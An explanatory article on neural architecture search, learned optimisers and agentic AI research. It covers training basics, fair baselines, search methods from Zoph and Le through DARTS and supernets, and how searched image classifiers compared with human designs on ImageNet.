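# Neural architecture search and learned optimisers: can AI systems design better AI?

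## What would count as an AI system designing a better AI?

Neural architecture search and learned optimisers are two lines of research in which a program does part of an AI designer's job. Architecture search looks for the structure of a neural network. A learned optimiser replaces the hand-written rule engineers use to train the network. Since 2025, agents have taken on both jobs. An agent is a language model that repeatedly writes code, runs experiments and reads the results. Whether any of these programs has designed a better AI depends partly on what it has done and partly on what "better" means.

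### Training a network

A neural network is a very long formula with adjustable numbers. Data enter as numbers (the pixels of an image, or codes for pieces of text), pass through layers of simple units, and come out as a prediction. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds another number called the bias, applies a simple function, and passes the result to the next layer. The weights and biases are the network's parameters, and a large language model has billions of them. The architecture is the choice of which operations the network applies, in what order and at what size, and it stays fixed while the parameters change. Shukla, Sinha and Hamid (2026), in *Bilevel Optimization for Neural Architecture Search*, count it among the hyperparameters, the settings that somebody has to choose before training because training does not learn them.

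Training needs a measure of error, called the loss. A language model gives a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that might come next in a text. Its loss is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that came next, averaged over a large amount of text. A model that gives the right token a probability of one in twenty has a loss of about 3.0 nats, and one that gives it a probability of one in two has a loss of about 0.7 nats. Lower is better, and small differences can matter. A drop of 0.02 nats means that the model gives the right token about 2% more probability on average.

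The gradient is a list with one entry per parameter. Each entry states how steeply the loss would rise if that parameter went up a little. Gradient descent moves every parameter the other way:

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, g_t$$

Here $\theta_t$ is all the parameters at step $t$, $g_t$ is the gradient on a small batch of data, and $\eta$, the learning rate, sets how far to move. A training run repeats this step many thousands of times. Engineers usually raise the learning rate over the first steps and lower it later. They then measure the loss on data held back from training, because a large enough network can memorise its training examples, including the noise in them.

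Plain gradient descent has one learning rate for everything, and that suits language models badly. Different groups of parameters in them can have gradients of very different sizes, as Ranganath (2026), in *Navigating LLM Valley*, points out in a survey of optimisers. (An optimiser is the rule that turns gradients into changes of the parameters; gradient descent is the simplest one.) The standard choice for language models has long been AdamW, which Loshchilov and Hutter (2017), in *Decoupled Weight Decay Regularization*, derived from an older optimiser, Adam. It keeps two running averages for each parameter:

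$$m_t = \beta_1 m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1)\, g_t \qquad v_t = \beta_2 v_{t-1} + (1-\beta_2)\, g_t^2$$

$$\theta_{t+1} = \theta_t - \eta\, \frac{\hat m_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \eta\lambda\,\theta_t$$

The average $m$ is a smoothed gradient, so the step follows the recent trend rather than the noise in a single batch. The average $v$ tracks how large the gradient has been, and dividing by its square root evens out the step sizes. If one parameter's gradient holds steady at 10 and another's at 0.001, gradient descent moves the first ten thousand times as far as the second. AdamW moves both by about $\eta$, since each gradient divided by its own typical size is 1. The hats mark a correction for both averages starting at zero, and $\epsilon$ is a very small number that prevents division by zero.

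The last term is weight decay, the "W" in AdamW, which pulls every parameter slightly towards zero at each step. Common implementations of Adam had added this decay to the gradient, so dividing by $\sqrt{\hat v_t}$ weakened it for parameters with large gradients. Loshchilov and Hutter applied the decay separately, which cut test error on image classification by 15% in relative terms. Humans chose the two averages, the square root and the separate decay. A learned optimiser replaces this formula with a small neural network.

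### Two nested loops

A training run is a loop, and around it sits another one. The inner loop trains a model. The outer loop changes something in the design, runs the inner loop again, compares the scores and keeps whatever scored better:

$$\omega^* = \arg\min_{\omega}\; L_{\text{val}}\big(\theta^*(\omega)\big), \qquad \theta^*(\omega) = \arg\min_{\theta}\; L_{\text{train}}(\theta;\,\omega)$$

Here $\omega$ is the design, $\theta^*(\omega)$ is the set of parameters that training finds under that design, and the outer loss is measured on held-out data. Shukla and colleagues compare this setup to a manufacturer who sets a wholesale price while anticipating how much a retailer will order at that price. The manufacturer can judge a price only by the order it produces, and likewise nobody can score an architecture properly without training it.

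The methods differ in what $\omega$ represents. In architecture search, $\omega$ is the architecture, chosen from a search space, which is the set of designs the search can propose. For a learned optimiser, $\omega$ is the optimiser's parameters. *Understanding and correcting pathologies in the training of learned optimizers* (2018) uses an update rule of the form $\theta_{t+1} = u(\theta_t, g_t, \ldots;\,\omega)$, and the outer loop, called meta-training, adjusts $\omega$ until the rule $u$ trains networks well. For an agent, $\omega$ is the text of a training program. Long before these methods existed, researchers ran the outer loop themselves, for example by trying a wider layer, waiting for the run to finish and keeping the change if the result improved.

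Automating the outer loop takes a lot of compute, because each outer step requires a whole inner run. *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020) reports that letting every run finish is impractical even for training tasks of moderate size. Meta-training therefore uses shortened runs to evaluate the optimiser, but the design that performs best on these may not be the best over a full run.

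The other difficulty is that a simple outer loop receives only the score. *Do Frontier Model Ingredients Add Up?* (Sengupta, 2026) describes such a fault in a set of small language models. At one layer width, a piece of graphics-processor code let each position in the text use information from the next token, which the model is supposed to predict. The resulting loss was very low but meaningless. Sengupta exposed the leak by altering later tokens, a test that had missed it at smaller widths. A program that used only the loss to compare designs would have kept the faulty one as the best.

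### Better by which measure

"Better" has at least three senses here. A design can reach higher accuracy, however much computing it uses; it can reach the same loss with less computing; or it can produce a model of equal quality that runs faster. The invented example below has two image classifiers, one designed by an engineer and one by a search program. A GPU-day is one graphics processor working for one day.

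| | Engineer's model | Program's model |
|---|---|---|
| Best accuracy | 80% | 81% |
| Training needed to reach 80% | 10 GPU-days | 6 GPU-days |
| Time to classify one image | 2 ms | 6 ms |
| Parameters | 50 million | 20 million |

The program's model is more accurate and takes less GPU time to train, but it runs much more slowly. If the owner stops training both models at 80% accuracy and runs them on the same kind of processor, the program's model saves four GPU-days in training but takes four milliseconds longer to process each image. After about 86 million images, the extra running time cancels out the saving. The program therefore designed the better AI for a research group that trains a model, tests it and moves on, but a worse one for a photo service. The program's model also has fewer parameters, and a paper could truthfully put that count in its title, which would make the model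 look more efficient than its rival.

The efficiency ranking of real models can also depend on the measure used. In *The Efficiency Misnomer*, Dehghani, Arnab and colleagues (2021) compared versions of the Transformer, the architecture behind most language models. One version reuses the same parameters at every depth, so it looks efficient by parameter count but inefficient by number of arithmetic operations. Another contains many alternative sub-networks but sends each token through only a few of its parameters, so it looks inefficient by parameter count but efficient by number of operations. Dehghani and colleagues also object to the common claim that a method does almost as well as its rival with a fraction of the training compute. The rival may not have been tuned to train with less compute, and with different settings it might reach the lower quality just as fast.

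For language models the usual measure is the training speed-up, the ratio of the training the baseline needs to the training a new method needs to reach the same loss. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, compute it by fitting a curve to AdamW's loss at different amounts of data and using it to estimate how much data AdamW would need to match the new optimiser. If AdamW needs 14 billion tokens to match the loss the new method reaches with 10 billion, the speed-up is 1.4×. This ratio leaves out differences in how long each training step takes. The optimisers that did best in their tests include Muon, a human-designed optimiser from 2024 that makes the update of each weight matrix roughly orthogonal, and such methods do extra arithmetic at every step. Good implementations keep the extra below 10%, which is negligible beside a speed-up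 of 1.4× but could cancel most of a speed-up of 1.1×.

### What a fair baseline needs

A design can only be judged better relative to a baseline, usually an existing human design, and the easiest way to make a new design look good is to choose a weak baseline. Many papers on new optimisers have claimed speed-ups of 1.4× to 2× over AdamW. Wen and colleagues got a speed-up of up to 2× by changing only the learning rate in a common AdamW recipe for a model of 100 million parameters. They then tuned eleven optimisers, including AdamW, with equal care. None beat AdamW by more than 1.4×, and the advantage fell to about 1.1× at 1.2 billion parameters.

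Tuning optimisers equally means finding the best settings for each one. The optimiser Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a comparison that uses the same value for both favours one of them. The optimiser with the lower loss halfway through a run may also end with the higher loss, because loss curves can cross as the learning rate falls near the end. Wen and colleagues therefore compare only finished runs.

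A fair comparison of optimisers also requires the same training data in the same order. Sophia's developers claimed a 2× speed-up over AdamW, whose learning rate they had tuned. But their code did not fully shuffle the training data, and Wen and colleagues found that this made the best learning rate for AdamW much lower than it would otherwise be. With proper shuffling, Sophia had no significant advantage on models below half a billion parameters. It's hard to call this careless, because the problem came from a detail of the data loader unrelated to the tuning.

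Luck can also make one design look better than another. A training run starts from random parameters and takes its data in a random order, so the same recipe run twice gives two different losses. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) likens repeating a run to measuring an object twice to learn how precise the ruler is. In *Pre-training under infinite compute* (2025), the losses from five runs of one recipe for a 300-million-parameter model had a standard deviation of about 0.008 nats. Two runs of that recipe would typically differ by about 0.01 nats. The problem is worse for an automated search, because it selects the best result. If a program tried a hundred equally good designs once each, with that much variation, the best would on average look about 0.02 nats better than the rest by luck alone. Benchmark accuracy can be noisier still. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), the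 scores of 1.3-billion-parameter models varied greatly between runs, even when the data came in the same order and only the starting parameters differed.

Even a gain that holds up in repeated runs over a plain baseline can vanish over a better one, as one of Sengupta's results shows. Sengupta tested five published improvements in one small language model, training 16 combinations of them twice each on the same amount of data. One of the five, a gate on the network's attention layers, cut the loss by 0.019 nats when added to the plain model, about five times the 0.0036-nat spread between repeated runs. Averaged over the 16 combinations, it gained nothing. Sengupta had narrowed other layers to make room for the gate's parameters, so the result shows only that the gate was a poor use of those parameters. Programs that start from an old or simple design and improve it are especially likely to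 find gains that vanish in this way.

### Three claims of rising strength

If the program's design wins a fair comparison, the weakest claim is that the program improved a component within limits that people set. For example, an engineer lists the permitted layer types and widths, and the program finds the best combination, which beats the engineer's own design. This is useful, but the engineer had already decided which layers were allowed and which score to optimise.

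A stronger claim is that the program proposes designs outside those limits, such as an operation that nobody had put on the list. The boundary is blurry because a program that writes ordinary code can express any network, so formally nothing lies outside its search space. A more practical test is how much of the winning design people had already supplied, whether through the list, the starting code or, for a language model, the published research in its training data.

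The strongest claim is that the program's improvements make the program itself a better designer. The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good, who reasoned in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) that a machine far better than people at all intellectual activities could design still better machines, since designing machines is one of those activities, and that an "intelligence explosion" would follow. The programs at issue here, by contrast, improve one part of a system, and most such improvements do not make the program a better designer. A better image classifier, for example, does not search for architectures. A learned optimiser comes closer, since it can in principle train the next learned optimiser. So does an agent that finds a cheaper way to train language models, since its own successor will be a language model.

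Testing this claim, unlike the other two, requires giving the old designer and the improved one the same task and computing budget and seeing which finds the better design. Faster progress that comes from buying more chips would not count. One success would also not show that the gains compound, which depends on how they change from round to round.

People often confuse this third claim with full autonomy. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, from June 2026, defines recursive self-improvement as an AI system designing and developing its own successor with no human help, and the company wrote that it had not reached that point. Turing Post, a newsletter on AI, distinguishes an AI contribution that makes the next round of development more effective from the further step of a process that continues without people directing it. An agent and a researcher could improve the agent's successors round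 after round, with the researcher choosing the problem every time. This would satisfy the third claim but fall well short of Anthropic's definition.

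## How does a program search for a neural architecture?

Neural architecture search (NAS) automates the outer loop for one part of the design, the structure of the network. It needs a search space, a strategy for picking the next candidate, and a way to score candidates. Researchers have tried this since at least the 1990s (White, Zela and colleagues, 2021, *How Powerful are Performance Predictors in Neural Architecture Search?*), but the modern revival dates from 2016. The method that started the revival was simple but required an enormous amount of computation. Most later methods keep its outline but score candidates with less computation than training each one in full would take.

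### A controller that writes architectures

*Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning* (Zoph and Le, 2016) represents a neural network as a string of symbols. A small recurrent network, the controller, generates the string one symbol at a time, and each symbol influences the choice of the next. The strings describe image classifiers built from convolutional layers, which slide small grids of weights (filters) across an image and respond to patterns such as edges. For each layer, the controller chooses a filter height of 1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels, a width from the same list, and 24, 36, 48 or 64 filters, which gives 64 possible combinations. It also chooses which earlier layers feed into this one. It makes each choice by assigning every option a probability and drawing one at random according to those probabilities.

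The program then builds the network, known as a child, and trains it for 50 epochs (passes through the training data) on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images in ten classes. The child's accuracy on 5,000 held-back images is the reward. This method is called reinforcement learning because the program tries actions and makes those that led to higher rewards more likely.

Ordinary gradient descent cannot do this job, because there is no slope between a filter of width 3 and one of width 5. The REINFORCE rule, which dates from 1992, avoids the problem by adjusting the probabilities of the choices:

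$$\nabla J(\theta_c) \approx \frac{1}{m}\sum_{k=1}^{m} (R_k - b) \sum_{t} \nabla \log P\big(a_{k,t} \mid \text{earlier choices};\,\theta_c\big)$$

Here $\theta_c$ is the controller's parameters, $J$ is the expected reward, $m$ is the number of children in a batch, $a_{k,t}$ is the choice the controller made at step $t$ for child $k$, and $R_k$ is that child's reward. The baseline $b$ is a moving average of earlier rewards. Suppose $b$ is 0.80 and two children score 0.85 and 0.70. The update makes every choice in the first child more likely, with weight 0.05, and every choice in the second less likely, with weight 0.10. This assigns credit crudely, because a good layer in a bad network becomes less likely along with everything else in that network. Such errors average out only over a large number of children, and Zoph and Le trained 12,800.

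They also cubed the accuracy before using it as the reward, which makes differences among good networks count for more. An improvement from 90% to 92% adds about 0.05 to the reward, while one from 50% to 52% adds less than 0.02.

*From Memorization to Creativity* (Khalid, Ignatov and Timofte, 2026) uses the same loop but replaces the controller with a language model. The model writes image classifiers as Python programs, and each valid program is trained for a single epoch. The language model is then fine-tuned on the programs that pass 40% accuracy and differ enough from earlier ones. The paper repeats this for 22 cycles. This update uses only the programs that passed, whereas REINFORCE also pushes the controller away from poor designs.

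### Searching for a cell

Zoph and Le's search covered the whole network, which made it hard to run on large datasets. In *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues noticed that the best human designs repeat one motif many times. They therefore searched only for the motif, which they called a cell, and stacked copies of it, each with its own weights.

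Their networks, the NASNets, use two types of cell. A normal cell keeps the image the same size, and a reduction cell halves its height and width. The controller builds each type from five blocks. For each block, it chooses two inputs from the outputs of the previous two cells and of earlier blocks, an operation for each input, and whether to add the two results or place them side by side. It therefore makes five choices per block and 50 for the two types of cell. The 13 available operations include several convolutions and several kinds of pooling, which replaces each small patch of the image with its average or maximum.

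The cell also lets researchers search on a small proxy task. Zoph and colleagues searched on CIFAR-10, then stacked more copies of the cell, widened them and trained the resulting network from scratch on ImageNet, a far larger image collection. This approach assumes that a cell that does well in a small network will also do well in a large one.

People still fixed the order of the cells, the number of repeats and the number of filters, and they chose the 13 operations because these were common in the published literature. The program that designed NASNet therefore improved a component within limits that people set.

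### How many candidates there are

Even within these limits, many different cells are possible. The cell space of DARTS, a method from 2018, is the easiest to count. Each cell has four nodes and takes the outputs of the previous two cells as its inputs. Each node takes two different earlier results, applies one of seven operations to each, and adds the outputs.

The first node can only take the two cell inputs, so there is one possible pair. The second node has three earlier results to draw from, which gives three pairs. The third has four, giving six pairs, and the fourth has five, giving ten. The number of ways to wire the cell is

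$$1 \times 3 \times 6 \times 10 = 180$$

Each node also needs two operations, with $7 \times 7 = 49$ combinations. Over four nodes this makes

$$180 \times 49^4 = 180 \times 5{,}764{,}801 \approx 1.04 \times 10^9$$

or about a billion cells. A network needs a normal cell and a reduction cell, and the program picks them independently, so there are about $(10^9)^2 = 10^{18}$ pairs. If scoring a pair took one second, scoring all of them would take some 34 billion years.

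The count overstates the variety, since different descriptions can produce the same network. NAS-Bench-201, a collection of fully trained small networks that researchers use to test search methods, has 15,625 descriptions but only 6,466 distinct architectures. Many of the distinct architectures presumably perform similarly. All $10^{18}$ pairs are also limited to the seven listed operations.

### Evolution

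Real, Aggarwal and colleagues (2018), in *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search*, searched the NASNet space with no controller at all. Their program starts with a population of 100 random architectures, trains each one, and then repeats a short cycle:

1. Draw 25 networks at random from the population.
2. Take the most accurate of them as the parent.
3. Copy its architecture and make one small random change.
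4. Train the child and add it to the population.
5. Remove the oldest network, however accurate it is.

The program changes an architecture by rerouting one input to a different earlier result or swapping one operation for another. Occasionally it makes no change and trains the same architecture again. Real and colleagues stopped the search after 20,000 networks, then enlarged the best ones and trained them for longer.

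Regularised evolution differs from the usual version in the last step of the cycle. The usual version discards the worst network in the sample, so a network that got a high score by luck can stay in the population for the whole search and keep producing children. Regularised evolution removes every network after 100 cycles. The most accurate of the hundred has about a 22% chance of appearing in any one sample, so it becomes a parent about 22 times before it is removed, and its design lasts only if the children also score well in their own training runs. Real and colleagues say this makes the search explore more widely, because it does not settle on a few good models too early.

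Regularised evolution is a simple algorithm, which may be why it is still in use. *Agentic Neural Architecture Search* (Jeong, Kim and Kim, 2026) uses a language model to design a network and mark up to 20 places where parts can change, with up to eight alternatives for each. Regularised evolution then searches the combinations. When a preliminary experiment let every operation vary, the search space grew to as many as $10^{90}$ configurations, too many to search usefully, so a person or program still has to decide which parts should vary.

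### Weight sharing

Both the controller and evolution train each candidate network, record a single score and throw the weights away. Pham, Guan and colleagues (2018), in *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing*, identified this as the main waste. Their method, ENAS, treats every candidate as a path through one large network, often called a supernet. Two candidates that apply a 3×3 convolution at the same place share the weights for it.

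ENAS alternates between two phases. In the first, the program holds the controller fixed and trains the shared weights for one pass through the data, drawing a new candidate at each step and updating only the weights that candidate uses. In the second, it holds the weights fixed and trains the controller with REINFORCE, using accuracy on a small batch of validation images as the reward. Scoring a candidate therefore takes one quick test instead of a training run. At the end, the program draws several candidates, keeps the one with the best score and trains it from scratch. One of the spaces Pham and colleagues searched consisted of 12-layer networks with six possible operations per layer and free choice of connections between layers, which gives $6^{12} \times 2^{66} \approx 1.6 \times 10^{29}$ networks.

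Because the shared weights have to work for thousands of candidates, they may not suit any of them well, and the candidate that performs best with them may not be the one that would perform best with its own weights. White and colleagues report that researchers disagree about how well architectures can be ranked using shared weights, although searches that use them have still found strong networks.

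Cai, Gan and colleagues (2019), in *Once-for-All*, wanted to skip the final training as well, so that an engineer could cut a finished network out of the supernet for any device. Their image classifier has five units, each with two, three or four layers, and each layer has three possible widths and three filter sizes. A layer therefore has nine versions, and the total is

$$(9^2 + 9^3 + 9^4)^5 \approx 2 \times 10^{19}$$

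sub-networks, all stored in 7.7 million parameters. Training random sub-networks from the start made them interfere with one another, and accuracy dropped significantly. Cai and colleagues instead trained the largest network first and then admitted smaller ones in stages: smaller filters, then fewer layers, then narrower layers. The smaller networks start from useful weights this way. A 5×5 filter, for instance, is the centre of a trained 7×7 filter after a small learned adjustment, and a narrow layer keeps the channels with the largest weights.

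Researchers have since applied supernets to language models. In *Super Apriel*, Ostapenko, Li and colleagues (2026) gave each layer of a 48-layer, 15-billion-parameter model four ways to combine information across tokens. Full attention compares each token with all earlier ones. Another option restricts the comparison to a window of the latest 4,096 tokens, and the other two carry a running summary of fixed size. There are $4^{48}$, or about $8 \times 10^{28}$, ways to assign these options to the layers. At each training step, the program picks one option per layer at random and trains the model to imitate the original.

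When layer types are picked at random, an even split with 12 layers of each type comes up about $10^{26}$ times as often as full attention in all 48 layers, because far more assignments produce it. Extreme designs therefore get practically no training as complete networks. In a later stage, Ostapenko and colleagues addressed this by training only on a short list of promising assignments.

### Gradient descent on the architecture

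Weight sharing made each test cheap, but ENAS still had to try one discrete candidate after another. Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the discrete choice during the search. Where a connection between nodes $i$ and $j$ would need one operation, DARTS applies all of them and takes a weighted average:

$$\bar{o}^{(i,j)}(x) = \sum_{o \in \mathcal{O}} \frac{\exp\!\big(\alpha_o^{(i,j)}\big)}{\sum_{o' \in \mathcal{O}} \exp\!\big(\alpha_{o'}^{(i,j)}\big)}\; o(x)$$

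Here $\mathcal{O}$ is the list of operations, and each has an adjustable score $\alpha$. The fraction is the softmax function, which turns any set of scores into positive shares that add up to 1. If three operations all have a score of 0, each gets a third. If the scores change to 2, 0 and −1, the shares become 84%, 11% and 4%. Because the shares change smoothly with the scores, the validation loss has a gradient with respect to the scores, and the program can improve the architecture the same way it improves weights.

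During the search every node receives all earlier results, which makes 14 connections per cell. Each connection has eight options, the seven operations plus a "zero" that means no connection, and each option has a score. Two cells therefore have 224 scores, which the search uses in place of the $10^{18}$ pairs counted above.

The optimisation has the same two nested loops as before, now with $\alpha$ as the design: DARTS minimises $L_{\text{val}}(w^*(\alpha),\alpha)$ over $\alpha$, where $w^*(\alpha)$ is the set of weights that minimises $L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha)$. Taken literally, this would require a complete training run before each change to $\alpha$. Liu and colleagues replace the fully trained weights with the current weights after one more training step:

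$$\nabla_{\alpha} L_{\text{val}}\big(w^*(\alpha),\alpha\big) \approx \nabla_{\alpha} L_{\text{val}}\big(w - \xi\,\nabla_w L_{\text{train}}(w,\alpha),\;\alpha\big)$$

where $\xi$ is the size of that step. The program then alternates: it updates $\alpha$ on validation data, updates $w$ on training data, and repeats. Setting $\xi$ to zero is faster, since it ignores how the weights would respond to a new architecture, but it gave somewhat worse cells. The separation of the data matters too. When Liu and colleagues tried fitting $\alpha$ and $w$ in turn to the same pooled data, the cells came out worse than a random-search baseline, probably because the architecture had overfitted.

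Once the search ends, the program converts the mixture into an ordinary network. For each node, it keeps the two strongest connections from different earlier results, each with its top-scoring operation (ignoring "zero"), and it trains the resulting cell from scratch. This changes little if one operation holds 84% of the weight, but if the shares are 36%, 33% and 31%, the program discards most of what the node was computing, and the resulting network may behave quite differently from the mixture that scored well. Liu and colleagues acknowledged this gap and suggested gradually sharpening the softmax so that one option dominates by the end of the search.

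*DASH* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) starts from a finished language model with 3 billion parameters and 36 layers, and searches for layers that can do without full attention. In 35 of the layers, the search mixes full attention, attention over a short window, and a "linear" form that needs less computation and has already been trained to imitate the original layer. All the weights stay frozen, so the search adjusts only 105 scores and takes about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Its loss measures how far the mixture's predictions depart from the original model's, and adds a penalty for attention that needs more computation. Without the penalty, the search would choose full attention in every layer, since that is what the original model uses.

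This is a much narrower task than designing a cell. The search starts with a working language model and selects where to trim it, and further training then adapts the chosen network.

### Predicting the score

A search can also estimate how good a candidate would be without training it fully or building a supernet. White and colleagues compared 31 such predictors by their preparation time and their time per candidate. Early stopping needs no preparation, but the search must partly train every candidate. To use a learned predictor, the search must first fully train a set of networks and fit a model to their descriptions and accuracies, but each prediction then takes under a second.

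In one test on NAS-Bench-201, the best predictor at its budget took about as much preparation time as 55 full training runs. It reached a Kendall rank correlation of 0.73, which means that, if there are no ties, it ordered about 86% of network pairs correctly. That is accurate enough to discard weak candidates but not to pick the best of several similar ones.

The cheapest scores need no training at all. One of them, which *FreeREA* (2022) uses, passes 64 inputs through a network with random weights and records which units switch on for each input. The program then builds a table of how many units agree for every pair of inputs, and the score is the logarithm of the table's determinant:

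$$s = \log\,\lvert \det K_H \rvert$$

An example with two inputs and ten units shows why. If the two inputs produce different responses in four units, the table has 10s on the diagonal and 6s elsewhere, and its determinant is $100 - 36 = 64$. If the responses differ in only one unit, the 6s become 9s and the determinant falls to $100 - 81 = 19$. If the responses are the same in every unit, the determinant is 0, and the network cannot distinguish the two inputs. A high score therefore means that the untrained network already responds differently to different inputs.

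*ProxyBO* (2021) describes other training-free scores, such as snip and synflow, that multiply each parameter by its gradient and combine the results. Each product estimates how much a loss would change if that parameter were removed.

The evidence that training-free scores work is mixed. Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) report in *CoRA-NAS* that no single training-free score reliably beats a plain count of parameters or arithmetic operations across different search spaces. Scores that track size do well when the candidates differ in width and badly when they differ in wiring, while scores that track wiring do the reverse. Some scores, including synflow, are nearly equivalent to parameter counts.

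Yang and colleagues combine five scores to rank candidates, then correct the ranking with a little real training. They train about 6.4% of the candidates for a few epochs (1,000 short runs for NAS-Bench-201), extrapolate the learning curves, and fit a model to the errors of the initial ranking. Across four image benchmarks, the lowest Spearman rank correlation with true accuracy was 0.715, where 1 is a perfect ordering. Nobody could train 6.4% of $10^{18}$ candidates, so in a space that large the method has to start from a sampled pool.

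### Searching for speed

If the network has to run on a phone, the search should aim for speed as well as accuracy. The number of arithmetic operations is an imperfect measure of speed, because the time a device takes also depends on how the operations fit its hardware. A NASNet and the human-designed MobileNet need about the same number of multiply-and-add operations per image, 564 and 575 million, but *MnasNet* (2018) gives their times on a Pixel phone as 183 and 113 milliseconds.

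The MnasNet search therefore ran every candidate on real phones and put the measured time into the reward:

$$R(m) = \mathrm{ACC}(m) \times \left[\frac{\mathrm{LAT}(m)}{T}\right]^{-0.07}$$

ACC is accuracy, LAT is the measured time per image, and $T$ is the target time. The exponent is based on a rule of thumb that doubling the time usually raises accuracy by about 5% in relative terms. With a target of 75 milliseconds, a network that takes exactly that long and is 75% accurate gets a reward of 0.75. One that takes 150 milliseconds must be nearly 79% accurate to get the same reward. The rest of the search uses Zoph and Le's controller with a newer reinforcement-learning rule.

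The MnasNet space also dropped the single repeated cell. Early layers handle large images and take more time than late ones, so it makes sense to let them differ. The program searched each of five blocks separately and repeated one layer design within a block. With 432 options per block, this gives about $10^{13}$ networks, compared with $10^{39}$ if every layer in a typical 15-layer network could vary freely. The options for the number of layers and their widths were small steps up or down from MobileNetV2, a human design, so people supplied the starting point as well as the parts.

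Measuring each candidate on each device is laborious when there are many devices. Cai and colleagues measured the accuracy of 16,000 sub-networks of their supernet once, fitted a predictor to the results, and built a table of running times for each device. An evolutionary search then uses only the predictor and the device's table, so adding a new phone just requires a new table.

Searches for language models also use measured speed. *Nemotron-Flash* (2025) measures efficiency as the time a candidate takes to generate 8,000 tokens on one graphics processor. Ostapenko and colleagues timed their four options in complete models and found that running time depends on how many layers use each option and hardly on which layers those are. Their program can therefore add up the time for any assignment of options to layers and look for the best predicted quality at each speed.

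DASH, by contrast, calculates its penalty from a formula. The penalty is proportional to the window's share of the text for windowed attention and zero for linear attention. Ostapenko and colleagues' timings suggest that this understates how long the faster options take. Their window covered a quarter of a 16,000-token text, yet a windowed layer took 48% as long as full attention, and the two running-summary methods took 14% and 21% as long. The models and hardware differ, so the figures do not carry over directly, but a search that minimises a formula can settle on a network that is slower in use than the formula implies.

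## Did searched architectures beat the ones people designed?

In image classification, searched architectures beat human designs for a few years. From 2017 to about 2020, they held or shared the best accuracy among models trained on ImageNet alone. Researchers then retrained older human designs with newer methods and closed most of the gap. In language, no search has yet produced a replacement for the Transformer. Search has done much better at the narrower job of fitting a known design to a particular phone, chip or memory limit.

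### Image classification, 2017 to 2019

ImageNet has about 1.3 million training photographs in 1,000 classes. Accuracy here means the share of held-back photographs that a network labels correctly at the first guess. Zoph and colleagues' largest NASNet reached 82.7%, the same as SENet, a human design that had just won the 2017 ImageNet contest. They reported a lead of 1.2 points over the best published human design, although their results also included SENet. NASNet needed little more than half as much arithmetic as SENet. A small NASNet was more accurate than MobileNet at a similar operation count, with 74.0% against 70.6%, but it ran much more slowly on a phone.

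Real and colleagues evolved their networks, the AmoebaNets, in the same search space as NASNet. At NASNet's size they did about as well, with 82.8% accuracy. Enlarging one to 469 million parameters raised this to 83.9%, a record at the time. But nobody had enlarged a human design by the same amount, so the record is little evidence that the evolved design was better.

| Network | Origin | Accuracy | Parameters | Multiply-adds per image |
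|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | people | 76.0% | 26M | 4.1B |
| SENet | people | 82.7% | 146M | 42B |
| NASNet-A (large) | search | 82.7% | 89M | 24B |
| AmoebaNet-A | search | 82.8% | 87M | 23B |
| MobileNetV2 | people | 72.0% | 3.4M | 0.30B |
| MobileNetV3-Large | search, then people | 75.2% | 5.4M | 0.22B |
| EfficientNet-B0 | search | 77.1% | 5.3M | 0.39B |
| EfficientNet-B4 | search, then a scaling rule | 82.9% | 19M | 4.2B |
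| EfficientNet-B7 | search, then a scaling rule | 84.3% | 66M | 37B |

The margins are wider for networks meant for phones. Howard, Sandler and colleagues (2019), in *Searching for MobileNetV3*, started from a network that the MnasNet search had found, then used a second program to trim its layers one at a time to save running time. MobileNetV3-Large was 3.2 points more accurate than the human-designed MobileNetV2 and about 20% faster on a Pixel phone. Howard and colleagues also did some of the design by hand. They rebuilt the last few layers, which saved 7 milliseconds with almost no loss of accuracy, halved the number of filters in the first layer, and swapped in an activation function (the simple function each unit applies to its sum) that was faster to compute.

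EfficientNet, which Tan and Le published in 2019, needs more careful separation, because its best-known results combine a searched network with a rule that people wrote. The search produced only the smallest model, B0. It used MnasNet's method but counted arithmetic operations in place of time on a phone. Tan and Le then made B0 larger by multiplying three of its dimensions together:

$$\text{depth} \times 1.2^{\varphi} \qquad \text{width} \times 1.1^{\varphi} \qquad \text{image side} \times 1.15^{\varphi}$$

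The amount of computation grows in proportion to depth and to the square of both width and image side length, so raising $\varphi$ by one multiplies computation by $1.2 \times 1.1^2 \times 1.15^2 \approx 1.9$. People chose the form of the rule, and a small grid search on B0 set the values 1.2, 1.1 and 1.15. All 7.2 points between B0 and B7 come from scaling up B0 with this rule, with no further architecture search.

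The rule also helps human designs. Enlarging ResNet-50 this way to about 16 billion multiply-adds gave 78.8% accuracy, compared with 78.1% from adding depth alone. For B0 at 1.8 billion, the figures were 81.1% and 79.0%.

EfficientNet-B0 is a better test of the search itself. It was more accurate than ResNet-50 with a tenth of the arithmetic, but nobody had designed ResNet-50 to save arithmetic. A widened MobileNetV2 is a closer comparison. It reached 74.7% accuracy with 585 million multiply-adds, and B0 scored 2.4 percentage points higher with a third fewer. Some of that gain may come from the training recipe, which also differed.

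### The old designs, retrained

ResNet dates from 2015, and its usually quoted accuracy came from training methods of about that age. In *Revisiting ResNets*, Bello, Fedus and colleagues (2021) raised the accuracy of a 200-layer version from 79.0% to 82.2% by changing only how they trained it. Two small, well-known changes to the architecture then brought it to 83.4%. In *ResNet strikes back*, Wightman, Touvron and Jégou (2021) trained the unmodified ResNet-50 for 600 passes through the data with stronger image distortions, a different loss and a different optimiser, and got 80.4%.

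EfficientNet-B4 needs about as much arithmetic as ResNet-50 and led it by 6.9 points in the original comparison. Its lead over the retrained ResNet-50 is 2.5 points, which suggests that nearly two thirds of the original lead came from the training recipe. This estimate is rough, because B4 might also have gained from a newer recipe.

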